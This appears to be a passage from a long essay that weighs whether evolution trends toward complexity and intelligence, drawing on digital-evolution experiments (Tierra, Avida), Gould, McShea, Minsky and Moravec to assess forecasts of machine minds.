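Dyson also drew attention to some little-known early experiments. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli used one of the first digital computers, at the Institute for Advanced Study in New Jersey, to test whether evolution would occur among numbers. The computer had about five kilobytes of memory. Barricelli set up a ring of 512 cells, each empty or holding a number, and chose the first numbers by drawing cards from a shuffled deck. His rules let a number reproduce only when different numbers were present. Over thousands of generations,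 groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, and some could repair themselves after losing members.

Then parasites appeared, single numbers that reproduced more than once per generation. They overwhelmed the more complex groups and brought evolution to a halt, so Barricelli changed the rules to stop them. Evolution also stagnated when the survivors had no competitors or challenges left. Barricelli had shown that something like evolution could happen in a computer, but he had to intervene to keep it going.

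### Whose side nature is on

In the preface to his book, Dyson described evolution as a game with three players: humans, nature and machines. He wrote that he was "firmly on the side of nature" but suspected that nature was "on the side of the machines". The literary agent John Brockman repeated the idea when he introduced an extract from the book in 1997.

Kelly noted in *Out of Control* that natural selection follows from the laws of probability wherever its conditions hold. It therefore cannot literally prefer one species to another. After ships brought rats to islands where birds nested on the ground, for example, the rats multiplied and many of the birds died out, because the rats ate eggs and the birds had no defence against them.

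Dyson may have meant only that selection does not protect humans, or living tissue in general. That is true, but it makes nature neutral between humans and machines. He may instead have meant that machines will outcompete people. That is a forecast, and the evidence for it has to come from what machines can do and how they spread. At present, a type of machine becomes common mainly because people buy or copy it.

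Dyson may also have meant, more boldly, that evolution might be a kind of mind and so could have favourites. Butler had credited whole species with a kind of intelligence, and Barricelli argued that the shared genes of a species form a "collective intelligence mechanism" for solving problems. Dyson was sympathetic to these ideas and wrote that intelligence is all about efficient search.

But evolution can be good at finding solutions without tending to solve any particular kind of problem. Blind cave fish, for example, lost the eyes their ancestors had evolved. Selection might likewise produce intelligent machines under some conditions and eliminate intelligence under others.

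### Tierra's shrinking programs

In 1995 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed *Out of Control* for *Technology Review*. She expected biologically inspired methods to be the future of computing, though she called them "promising but not proven" and worried about Kelly's "almost religious faith in evolution". The ecologist Thomas Ray's system Tierra had by then provided some of the best evidence. Ray described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), in the same volume as Farmer and Belin's paper.

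Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. It located its beginning and end, calculated its length, claimed a block of memory of that size, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. He put this ancestor into an empty memory and let the computer make occasional random errors. When the memory filled, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Ray set the programs no task, but those that copied themselves quickly left more copies.

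Parasites soon evolved. One type had only 45 instructions and had lost its copying instructions, so it used those of a neighbouring program. It needed less time and space than its host but could not reproduce without a host, and parasites became scarce when hosts did. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others even made parasites copy the host's code instead of their own.

Later still, programs with 22 instructions appeared that could copy themselves without a host. They needed 146 processor steps to make a copy, while the ancestor had needed 839.

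Nobody had designed the parasites or their enemies, so Tierra supports the claim that evolution can be inventive outside biology. It gives much less support to the claim that evolution leads toward complexity. Relationships between the programs became more elaborate, but the most efficient programs were about a quarter of the ancestor's length, because extra instructions took time to copy and usually brought no benefit. Innovation also slowed after an early burst. Ray later spread Tierra across a network of computers to give it a richer environment, but the explosion of complexity he had hoped for did not occur.

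Many of Ray's colleagues doubted that this was the same process as evolution in nature. *Out of Control* compares him to Benjamin Franklin, who had trouble persuading his friends that the small sparks in his laboratory were the same thing as lightning. Franklin was right, and Ray may have been too. But Ray's version was much less powerful than evolution in nature, and the futurists were making predictions about evolution on that larger scale.

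### What Avida had to reward

Digital evolution does produce complexity under some conditions, as Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami reported in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). Their experiment used a later system, Avida, whose programs also copy themselves with occasional errors but can gain extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers.

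The team rewarded nine operations. The hardest, called EQU, compares two binary numbers and marks the places where they match, so that 1100 and 1010 give 1001. To perform EQU, a program had to use its only basic logical instruction at least five times in the right arrangement. The ancestral program could copy itself but could not perform any logical operations.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations in which the team rewarded all nine operations, but in none of the 50 in which they rewarded only EQU. Programs reached EQU by building on easier operations, which had spread only because they were useful at the time. No single easier operation was essential, and EQU could still evolve by other routes when the team stopped rewarding some of them. A few of the mutations along the way harmed the programs when they first appeared.

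The result shows that small, unplanned steps can build a complicated function, which some people doubt. It also explains why the programs in Ray's Tierra became simpler, since they gained nothing from doing logic. But the team chose the rewards, and even with all of them, 27 of the 50 populations never reached EQU. Complexity in Avida depended on what the environment rewarded and partly on luck. If artificial life is to become intelligent by evolving, its environment will have to reward intelligence and many of the steps toward it.

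### Evolution that does not run out

Avida rewarded its programs for nine operations, and after those there were no more rewarded operations to discover. Life on Earth has not yet run out of novelty. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing significant novelty for as long as it runs.

The difficulty is to say what counts as significant. Random mutation can produce new sequences forever, most of them useless. The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a way of measuring this, which they developed with Emile Snyder in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998). They gave each component of a system, such as a gene or a type of program, a counter that rises for as long as the component persists. If aᵢ is the count for component i, and D is the number of components present, the mean activity is:

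Ā = (Σ aᵢ) / D

If three components have counters at 5, 10 and 30, the total is 45 and the mean is 15. A useful component tends to last, so its counter climbs, but some useless ones last by luck. Bedau and his colleagues therefore ran a second version of the system with the same rates of birth, death and mutation, in which reproduction was random. They counted a component as adaptive only if its counter rose higher than luck could explain. They called evolution unbounded if new adaptive components kept arriving and total activity kept growing.

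By this test, the fossil record looked unbounded, but the artificial systems compared with it did not. The fossil result is less certain, because nobody can rerun the history of life with selection switched off, and recent rocks preserve more species than old ones. In 2001, the computer scientist Alastair Channon reported that his system, Geb, had passed the test. Few people would say that Geb's simple simulated creatures rival the living world, so a system can apparently keep producing lasting novelties without producing anything very impressive. The test therefore measures less than many people mean by open-endedness.

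Kelly thinks researchers have made surprisingly little progress on the deeper problem. In *Still Out of Control* (2021, updated May 2026), a retrospective on his blog The Technium, he wrote that people still did not know how to program evolutionary systems to evolve their own evolution. They also lacked a working measure of complexity and a working framework for making artificial life. When he was writing *Out of Control*, he would have guessed that at least one of these problems would be solved by now. He thought an AI that could make itself smarter seemed close but had not yet arrived.

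Some recent experiments have achieved partial self-improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues described a coding agent, a language model with tools and instructions, that rewrote its own tools. The system tested each new version on programming problems and kept an archive of versions, including some that scored poorly, because they might lead to better ones. The agent's score on one set of software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent did improve itself, but its language model stayed the same, and the researchers chose the test.

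*Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, went back to Core War, the 1980s computer game on which VENUS was based. Programs in the game compete for control of a computer's memory. The researchers had a language model write a new program in each round to beat all the earlier winners. Over many rounds, the winners became better at beating unfamiliar opponents, including programs written by people. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike. Kelly could fairly claim this convergence as support for his gullies, though it is less encouraging for anyone looking for endless novelty.

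### Shaping and letting go

Farmer and Belin started from almost the same beliefs about evolution as Kelly but gave nearly opposite advice. All three thought that evolution could run in machines, that deliberate design would speed it up, and that its products would eventually escape their makers' control.

Farmer and Belin argued for acting early because people could later lose control of artificial life. People would choose the form and "innate drives" of the first artificial organisms and might not get another chance. Farmer and Belin were most afraid of self-reproducing war machines, which might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone agreed to try, so they hoped for treaties that would suppress such weapons before anyone built them. They did not want to ban artificial life altogether, and thought that rejecting it without deeper consideration showed "a shallow anthropocentrism".

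This is consistent with Farmer and Belin's belief that artificial life was unavoidable, because economic incentives might guarantee that someone would create it without determining what kind it would be. It is harder to know how long any early influence would last. If designers make the first organisms cooperative but uncooperative variants spread faster, the original design may not matter after many generations. Farmer and Belin hoped that far greater intelligence might bring more enlightened behaviour, but they didn't explain why it would.

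Kelly expected the manufactured world to become autonomous, creative and "out of our control", and in *Out of Control* he called this "a great bargain". His main argument was that problems in a large, fast-changing network go around any central authority. So one of his "Nine Laws of God", the design rules that close the book, is to control from the bottom up. Others are to build complex systems from simple ones that already work, and to treat errors as part of creation.

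Kelly thought people should give up some control over machines, but not all of it. His summary in *Out of Control* recommends giving machines "guidelines and self-governance". In his retrospective for The Technium, he called the title his biggest regret, because he had been writing about a new, decentralised kind of control.

Researchers disagreed about whether to let their creations evolve. The computer scientist Danny Hillis wanted to evolve software for flying aeroplanes by having small hostile programs try to crash it, and said he would trust the result more than software he had written himself. Ralph Merkle, who was designing molecular machines that could copy themselves, did not want them to evolve, and proposed international rules to stop them from exchanging genetic information.

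The experiments suggest that people can steer evolution without designing its products. Barricelli stopped the parasites by changing his rules. Lenski and his colleagues rewarded simple operations and got a complicated one they had not written. This favours Farmer and Belin, and Kelly's more careful version of letting go. But these researchers controlled everything in a small artificial world, and could start again whenever a run went wrong.

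Kelly's advice to learn from errors works best when people can start again. A company can usually replace a faulty telephone program, but Farmer and Belin were thinking about self-reproducing weapons, where the first serious error might be irreversible.

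## Minsky and Gould in Scientific American, October 1994

Farmer, Belin and Kelly wrote about new life evolving in machines, but Minsky was more interested in people turning themselves into machines. His article appeared in the October 1994 special issue of *Scientific American* on life in the universe. According to the magazine's summary, people with artificial bodies and brains would live longer, grow wiser and "enjoy capabilities as yet unimagined".

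The same issue included Gould's *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*. Minsky described machine minds as a continuation of evolution, while Gould gave reasons to doubt that evolution had been heading toward minds. Neither article responded to the other.

### The limits that selection left

Minsky began with the human life span. He cited figures from the pathologist Roy Walford showing that the average had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75 in the 1990s, while the maximum seemed stuck near 115. (The record is now 122.) He attributed this limit to natural selection, which favours the genes of those who leave the most descendants. It therefore favours early reproduction and does little for adults once their young can manage without them. A Mediterranean octopus, for example, stops eating and starves after it spawns, but if an experimenter removes a certain gland, it eats again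 and lives twice as long. Minsky suggested that humans outlive other apes because grandparents could pass on useful knowledge.

Minsky also thought that evolution had given bodies poor ways to repair themselves. Many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and check them regularly, but no animal has a catalogue of which cells belong where. He supposed that such a system could not evolve, because it would stop mutation and leave the animal's descendants unable to adapt. This is doubtful, because harm to distant descendants cannot cause selection to remove a repair system that is useful now. An animal could also repair its own muscles and skin perfectly and still pass on mutations in its eggs or sperm. But his broader point is sound, because selection keeps whatever reproduces well enough, which may be far from the best possible design.

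Minsky saw similar limits in the brain. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, and found that nobody learned and later remembered more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, twelve hours of learning a day for a hundred years comes to about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Minsky concluded that living longer would not be enough and that people would eventually have to enlarge their brains.

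Minsky expected people to replace their body parts and brains in stages. Surgeons already replaced some organs, and might later connect devices to the brain through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins its two halves. Minsky thought engineers could eventually copy a whole brain without copying every detail, since each part of a brain has evolved to be unaffected by most of what happens inside the others. A million construction machines that each built a thousand parts a second could assemble a trillion-part brain in about 17 minutes. The new brain might think a million times faster than the old one, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year.

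Minsky called this way of making minds "unnatural selection", because it could use explicit plans and pass on acquired traits. Planning lets an engineer spend years on a prototype that does not work yet, whereas natural selection cannot make a species worse for a thousand generations to improve it later.

So far, Minsky had used evolution mainly to explain what is wrong with people. He thought human intelligence had reached a plateau, and asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Newton or Archimedes. But he also wrote that humans were wrong to see themselves as evolution's final product, and that they were now evolving faster than before. At the end of the article, he urged readers to make sure that the work of all the creatures that had lived and died in evolution did not end in "meaningless waste". This raises the ethical question of whether anyone can owe evolution anything,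 but Minsky was also making a claim about the history of life by presenting it as one long piece of work with minds as its product.

### Gould's left wall

Gould accepted that complex organisms appeared after simple ones. Cells with nuclei arose perhaps two billion years ago, and animals about 600 million years ago. He disagreed with the usual explanation that evolution favours complexity.

Gould thought that life had begun near the minimum complexity a living thing can have and still leave a fossil. He called this limit the left wall, because a graph of complexity puts the simplest organisms on the left. Lineages that started at the wall could only move toward greater complexity. A few did, so the complexity of the most complex organism alive tended to rise over time. But bacteria were the most common form of life 3.5 billion years ago, and Gould argued that they still are. They also live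 in a wider range of environments than any other group.

Gould saw no reason to expect natural selection to generally favor complexity, since a simpler body often works just as well. Tapeworms, for example, descend from worms that had a gut, but they no longer need one because they live in other animals' intestines and absorb food through their skin.

Gould also thought the timing did not fit a steady climb. For about five-sixths of its history, life was almost entirely single-celled. Then nearly all the major groups of animals appeared within a few million years. Gould argued that if complexity were so useful, it should have evolved sooner. This argument is weaker than his others, because the delay may have had another cause. Gould himself mentioned that the early atmosphere may have held too little oxygen for animals.

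Mass extinctions could also wipe out whatever progress selection had made. The asteroid that struck 65 million years ago may have raised enough dust to block sunlight for months. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, survived much better than most other plankton. Many could lie dormant, probably because their ancestors had needed to survive dark winters or shortages of the silica in their shells. This trait happened to help them in the disaster, although they were no better than other plankton at living in normal conditions.

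Gould expanded the argument in his book *Full House* (1996), where he compared it to a puzzle about baseball. Hitters occasionally used to finish a season with a batting average above .400 (a hit in more than 40 per cent of their official attempts), but nobody has done so in the major leagues since 1941. Gould argued that players in general had become better and more alike, not that hitters had become worse, while rule changes kept the league average about the same. As the spread between players shrank, the extreme scores disappeared. In the history of life the spread grew instead, and new extremes appeared.

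Gould conceded more in *Full House* than in his earlier work. Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002), by a critic who had exchanged hostile reviews with him, reports that Gould now accepted that the complexity of the most complex species may tend to grow, and that average complexity may have grown too. He still denied that this was progress, because he thought the growth was fundamentally random.

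### Random steps from a wall

A simple model shows how an average can rise without any preference. Suppose that 1,000 lineages start at the wall. In each round, every lineage takes one step toward the wall or away from it, with equal chances. A lineage standing at the wall can only step away. After n steps, the average distance from the wall is roughly:

√(2n / π)

For 100 steps this gives √63.7, or about 8. For 10,000 steps it gives about 80.

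| | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the wall | 8 | 80 |
| Commonest distance | 2 | 2 |
| Farthest of the 1,000 lineages (typical) | 34 | 340 |
| Share within ten steps of the wall | 73% | 9% |

No lineage in this model has a built-in tendency to rise. The average rises because the wall stops lineages from falling below zero, while nothing limits how high they can go. Someone who looked only at the farthest lineage would see it climb from 34 to 340 and might well suspect that something was pushing it upward.

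This is a passive trend, in which an average or a maximum rises because lineages spread out from a lower limit. In a driven trend, individual lineages tend to move in the same direction. If each lineage had a 55 per cent chance of stepping away from the limit, the average after 10,000 steps would be about 1,000 steps from it, and almost certainly no lineages would remain near it.

The model does not match Gould's picture exactly. The most common distance stays at two steps, but the share of lineages near the wall falls sharply, whereas Gould thought bacteria had remained dominant throughout. For bacteria to stay dominant, many of their lineages must have barely changed in complexity, or simple lineages must have kept branching into new ones. Both are plausible, but each adds an assumption to the random walk.

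*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, an unsigned critique of *Full House*, objects that more complex bodies use more energy, so every increase in complexity must be subject to selection. This is true, but a trend can be passive even if selection causes every step, as long as selection favours complexity in some lineages and simplicity in others about equally often.

Gould suggested that most lineages might have a slight tendency to become simpler. The critic also calls this absurd, arguing that if life started simple, the overall trend must have been upward. In the model, both can be true. If lineages away from the wall step toward it 51 per cent of the time, the average rises from zero and levels off at about 25.

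### Testing for a push

In the 1990s, the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed several tests for telling from fossils which kind of trend happened.

One way to tell whether a trend toward complexity is driven or passive is to look at the simplest members of the group. If they become more complex along with the rest, the trend is probably driven. If they stay as they were, the trend may be passive, but a weakly driven trend can also leave some lineages behind.

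A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants. In a driven trend, increases in complexity should outnumber decreases, while in a passive trend the two should be about equal. A caption in *Evolutionary Trends* explains that the descendants of a very simple ancestor will probably be more complex in either case, because they had little room to become simpler. So the comparison has to start with an ancestor well above the minimum complexity.

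Researchers can also distinguish the two kinds of trend using species from a single period. Both can produce a skewed distribution, with many simple species and a long tail of complex ones, so researchers examine the distribution within one related subgroup from far out in the tail. If the trend is passive, the wall is too far away to affect the subgroup, and its members should be spread fairly evenly around their average. If something is pushing all lineages toward complexity, the subgroup should be skewed in the same way as the whole.

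All of these tests require a measure of complexity. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, complained that the main evidence for rising complexity had always been a story of progress from single cells to invertebrates, fish, mammals and finally humans. He proposed counting the different kinds of parts or interactions in an organism, whatever they do. By this measure, a wrecked car would be as complex as a working one. Counting this way lets researchers measure complexity without first deciding which organisms are the most advanced.

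McShea also distinguished several kinds of complexity that people tend to confuse. Complexity can refer to parts or to interactions during development. For either, a researcher can count how many different ones there are at a single level, or count the levels nested within one another. An animal might have many kinds of cells but few interactions between them, so he doubted that anyone could say whether a human is more complex overall than a trilobite.

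McShea tried his approach on backbones. One of his measures is how much the vertebrae differ, on average, from their mean in some dimension, such as length. If five vertebrae are all 10 millimetres long, the score is 0. If they measure 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres, the mean is also 10, but the score is 2.4. He also corrected for the animal's size. The vertebrae of most fish are much alike, while those of mammals vary a great deal along the spine. The maximum complexity had therefore risen, and the average almost certainly had too. But the minimum had stayed at roughly the level of fish, and McShea found that descendants were not more likely to gain complexity than to lose it. This suggests a passive trend.

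Other results were less clear. John Cisne found in 1974 that swimming and crawling arthropods evolved more kinds of limbs over roughly the first half of their history, after which the number levelled off. The minimum number also rose for a time, which suggests that the trend was driven. In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, the lines where internal walls met the shell became more intricate and then slightly simpler. The researchers who measured these lines thought the trend was passive, although the minimum intricacy rose a little.

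The number of cell types had apparently grown across animals as a whole, but biologists have studied human cells far more closely than those of most other animals, and so have probably counted more types in humans. McShea concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism". He knew of no reliable evidence that humans were especially complex. He thought the human brain probably was, but that the branching tentacles of some marine worms might be too, and nobody had a way to compare them.

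Gould had been more confident two years earlier. He cited the studies of vertebrae and ammonoids as the first two tests of whether evolution favours complexity away from the wall, and reported that neither showed such a tendency. But he admitted that two studies were too few for a general conclusion.

Whether a trend is passive or driven can also depend on the scale. *Evolutionary Trends* includes a diagram in which each group of lineages spreads out passively while the groups move upward, so the overall trend is driven. In *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, Wang (2001) divided a single trend into a driven portion and a passive one. He applied the method to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, shellfish that look a little like clams. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether life as a whole has followed a passive or a driven trend.

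### Crustacean limbs and marine giants

Some trends do look driven. In *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008) measured how much a crustacean's limbs differ from one another. A lobster has separate limbs for sensing, feeding, fighting, walking and swimming, while some other crustaceans have long rows of similar limbs.

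The researchers compared 66 major groups, living and extinct, and found that limbs had become more varied over time. Then they matched extinct groups from the Paleozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, with related groups alive today. In 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure, the living group was more complex. If rises and falls in complexity were equally likely, 10 or more of the 12 pairs would show a rise only about 2 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the trend was probably driven.

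New groups of crustaceans tended to have more kinds of limbs than others of their time, and the groups that died out had fewer. This does not mean that selection favoured more complicated limbs in each population. *Complexity in Crustaceans* (2009), a post on a biology blog, points out that complexity could have increased because complex lineages split into new species more often or died out less often. A commenter added that insects evolved from within the crustaceans but were missing from the family tree the researchers had used.

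Later work has supported the trend but not settled how it happened. *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* concerns tagmosis, the division of an arthropod's segments into specialised regions such as a head and a trunk. It describes the increase in tagmosis as fairly clear but its origin and pace as poorly understood. In Science 2.0's *Increased complexity is this the first rule of evolution*, Adamowicz cautioned against generalising too far from the crustacean result, noting that it concerned animals with repeated body units and that bacteria, which are very simple, are among the most successful living things.

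Researchers have much more data on body size. Cope's rule, named after the American palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope, holds that lineages tend to get larger. According to Stanford News (2015), earlier studies had found that corals and dinosaurs seemed to follow the rule but birds and insects did not. Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals*, collected sizes for 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. Over that time, the average volume grew 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten.

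Although the minimum size did not rise, which is consistent with a passive trend, the researchers found that random drift from small ancestors could not explain the pattern. Most of the increase in average size came from some classes of animals producing more genera than others, not from steady selection for larger bodies within populations. For example, a sea might start with ten genera of small animals and ten of large ones. If the large ones branch into forty genera and the small ones remain at ten, the average size rises even if the animals in each group stay the same size.

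So Gould was probably wrong if he meant that no large trend is driven. But neither study found a driven trend toward intelligence. The trends they found were toward more specialised limbs and larger bodies, and neither change brings an animal closer to human reasoning such as mathematics.

### Dawkins and the arms race

Biologists disagreed about Gould's conclusion. *Better than bacteria*, the Independent's review of the British edition of *Full House*, suggested most modern biologists would agree with him, though for the wrong reasons. Shanahan's *Evolutionary Progress from Darwin to Dawkins* (1999) described biologists as still deeply divided.

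Dawkins, the best-known critic, reviewed *Full House* for the journal *Evolution* (*Human chauvinism*, 1997), and Gould reviewed a book by Dawkins in the same issue. In *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, Sterelny called the exchange "better tempered but no more complimentary" than Gould's earlier attack on Dawkins's ally Daniel Dennett.

Dawkins accepted that life as a whole has no drive toward humans, but he thought Gould had defined progress in a way that made it easy to reject. By Dawkins's definition, a lineage progresses when it becomes better adapted to its particular way of life by accumulating features that work together. An eye, for example, needs a lens, a retina and nerves that fit each other. Random wandering would almost never produce such a combination, so it must have come from a long series of improvements in the same direction.

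Dawkins thought that arms races, like the one between cheetahs and gazelles, kept such a series of improvements going. A change in the weather may reverse before a species has adapted to it, but a faster enemy is a lasting reason to improve. He did not expect any one race to last for the whole history of life. Extinction could end it, and then other animals would begin a new one.

This is a gap in Gould's account, because the complexity of a whole fauna is a poor guide to how well an eye works. But the two men disagreed less about the facts than the tone of their reviews implies. Gould had already accepted in his 1994 article that arms races can produce predictable local trends, and cited crabs that evolved stronger claws as the snails they ate evolved stronger shells.

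Dawkins's version of progress also gives little support to the idea that machines are the next stage. Bats got better at finding insects in the dark and moles got better at digging, but neither kind of progress leads to the other or to human intelligence. An arms race could favour intelligence if it helped an animal catch food or avoid being eaten, which depends on the animal and its enemies.

### A law of increasing function

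In 2023 a group of scientists proposed a much broader trend in "On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems", a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, suggesting that the same law covers living things, minerals and stars. The group included the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen, who had written about the clay hypothesis in *Genesis*.

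The law concerns functional information, a measure of how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do something at least as well as a given standard:

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

Here E is the standard, and F(E) is the fraction of all possible arrangements that meet it. A strand of RNA ten letters long has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million. If 1,024 of these can bind to a certain molecule with a given strength, the fraction is 1/1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only one sequence can bind more strongly, the functional information for that higher standard is 20 bits.

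Wong and his colleagues proposed that functional information increases whenever a system generates many different arrangements and some are more likely than others to last because of what they do. For minerals, lasting may simply mean being stable. The number of mineral species on Earth grew from a few to thousands as the planet cooled and as water, and later life, changed its surface.

If this is right, there is a general direction of the kind that Gould denied. But the law predicts an increase only where there is selection for some function, and the function can change, as it did when sight stopped being useful to cave fish. The law also does not require things to become larger or more complicated. The programs in Ray's Tierra, for example, became better at copying themselves as they became shorter.

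The biologist Robert Root-Bernstein replied in the same journal in 2024 that evolution is not driven toward greater information and complexity. The proposal is also difficult to test. Nobody can at present calculate functional information for a living cell, because that would require specifying which function matters and then working out what fraction of all possible arrangements of the cell's molecules could perform it. The calculation is possible for short strands of RNA, but results for them are not enough to establish a law about the history of life, let alone support a prediction about machines.

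### Design without a trend

If Gould was right, Minsky could not present machine minds as the next stage of a climb that began with bacteria. If large-brained primates evolved because something pushed nearly all primates toward larger brains, it would be reasonable to forecast further increases. But if they are only the far end of a spreading distribution, their descendants are about as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it, and the trend gives no reason to expect machines to continue it.

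In *The Pattern of Life's History*, a chapter of a 1995 book to which Minsky and Farmer also contributed comments, Gould argued that evolution had not been leading toward the human mind all along. The brain grew large for a few reasons on the African savanna, he argued, and could then do thousands of other things. Reading and writing, for instance, are far too recent for selection to have built the brain for them. But Gould insisted that by-products can be important. People may want to preserve science and music even if both began as side effects, so Minsky's wish not to see minds go to waste does not depend on minds having been a goal of evolution.

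Minsky's engineering doesn't depend on evolutionary progress either. People built carts even though no animal has ever evolved wheels on axles. If engineers can make a replacement for part of a brain, it will work just as well whether most lineages stay simple or every lineage becomes more complex. Minsky's account of human limits also fits Gould's view of selection quite well, because both men saw selection as adapting organisms to immediate conditions without any plan for improving them.

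Gould also accepted that technology advances. According to the Kirkus review of *Full House*, he wanted to speak of cultural "change" instead of "evolution", but credited inventions such as writing with enormous technical progress in a very short time. This is close to Minsky's distinction between natural and unnatural selection, but Minsky still called the second process evolution, which made it sound like a continuation of the first.

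Technology can be a driven trend in the plain sense that people try to improve it. Engineers will say, if asked, that they meant to make the fast chips faster. Simple things often survive alongside complicated ones, though, and factories still make cheap chips for toasters as well as the fastest processors. The minimum complexity has therefore hardly moved, so computing might look passive if that were the only test.

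A trend of this kind depends on what people want, and Minsky had some evidence about that. He tried out his ideas on several audiences and took informal polls. At least three-quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether living five hundred years would be boring, and what they would do if they outlived all their friends. His scientist friends had fewer doubts, and said they could use several centuries to solve the problems that interested them. Minsky found it worrying that so many people were resigned to dying. But if intelligent machines are to come from deliberate design and not from a tendency in nature, his audiences, and not only his friends, have some say in whether anyone builds them.

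## Moravec's comparison of robot generations with animal evolution

Minsky expected people to turn themselves into machines part by part, whereas Moravec thought robots would reach human intelligence separately from people, in four generations that he compared to groups of animals. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) calls the robots "universal" because one machine would run different programs for different chores, as a personal computer does. It gives their computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

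| Class of robot | Years | Computing power (MIPS) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Seeing, moving and handling objects in ordinary places |
| Mammal | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Learning from success and failure |
| Primate | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Reasoning |

Suppose a robot can't finish a job because part of the kitchen is too cramped. The owner of a reptile-class robot would have to rearrange the kitchen or find new software. A mammal-class robot would make several false starts and probably find its own solution. A primate-class robot would practise in simulation and probably succeed on its first real attempt. A human-class robot could also draw conclusions from what people told it. If someone mentioned that the bath was running, it would realise that the bath might overflow and would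 go to turn off the tap.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's power on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Some of these cells detect edges and movement, which robot vision programs also do, so he could compare the two. He judged that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match the retina, and ten thousand times as many to match the whole brain:

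1 billion × 10,000 = 10 trillion calculations a second = 10,000,000 MIPS

This is more than three times the figure he gave for human-class robots in the same article. A year later, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) raised the human-class figure to 30,000,000 MIPS and left the other three unchanged. By 1999 he had settled on 100,000,000 MIPS for the brain.

*Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), an updated version of Moravec's 1999 article, includes the longer calculation of the computing power needed to match the human brain. The retina checks about a million small regions of the image ten times a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions for each check. That comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits, so scaling by weight gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec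 rounded up to 100 million.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called estimating the brain's computing power from the retina's "a risky extrapolation". It assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. The estimate for the retina may also be too low, because biologists have since found that the retina sends the brain dozens of different kinds of signal.

But a tenfold error would move the forecast by less than seven years, because Moravec assumed the same growth in computing power as Farmer and Belin. It matters more whether a computer as fast as a brain could be made to do what a brain does. Moravec believed it could, but accepted that he might be wrong. If he was, he wrote, people would eventually find some skill that robots still lacked after their computers had caught up, but he saw no sign of one yet.

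### Fast computers and slow housework

Computers have caught up with the human brain, at least by Moravec's measure. In August 2025 the chip company Nvidia began selling the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, for about $3,500. Nvidia rates it at about two quadrillion operations a second, twenty times Moravec's highest estimate for the brain. These operations use very short numbers and are simpler than the instructions he counted, so the comparison is rough.

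Household robots have developed more slowly than Moravec expected. In 2008, he described the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner as "a simple beast" that moved at random and got stuck in clutter. He wanted one that would map the home, remember where to recharge and empty its own dustbin. Many robot vacuums now do all of this, but he had expected robots to do almost any simple chore by 2010.

In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, though they often made mistakes. That October, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and planned to have people guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. In 2025, therefore, robots were starting to do what Moravec had expected of his first two generations.

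Some of the abilities of his fourth generation arrived sooner. Language models can write programs, and can explain why a running bath might overflow, without ever having controlled a robot. Moravec partly foresaw this. In 1993 he noted that computers played chess at grandmaster level while robots struggled to move the pieces. He attributed the difference to evolution. Human ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but people had been reasoning abstractly for perhaps less than 100,000, so their brains were much better organised for the older skills. He expected artificial intelligence researchers to develop reasoning separately and roboticists to add it last. But he also thought programs would need a robot's simulation of the world to understand language well, and language models have managed surprisingly well without it.

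### A ladder made from a tree

The sequence of reptile, mammal, primate and human is not a line of descent through living animals. Living reptiles are not the ancestors of mammals, since the two lineages separated more than 300 million years ago, and humans are not descended from any living monkey.

Psychologists had made the same mistake. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that their colleagues compared fish, turtles, rats and monkeys as if these were successive stages on the way to humans. Comparing these animals can show how they differ, but not how human intelligence evolved, because none of them is descended from another.

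Birds fit Moravec's scheme especially poorly. They evolved from dinosaurs, and their closest living relatives are crocodiles, so they belong on the reptile side of the evolutionary tree. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull insects out of holes. A lineage can therefore reach what Moravec called the primate class without passing through the mammal class.

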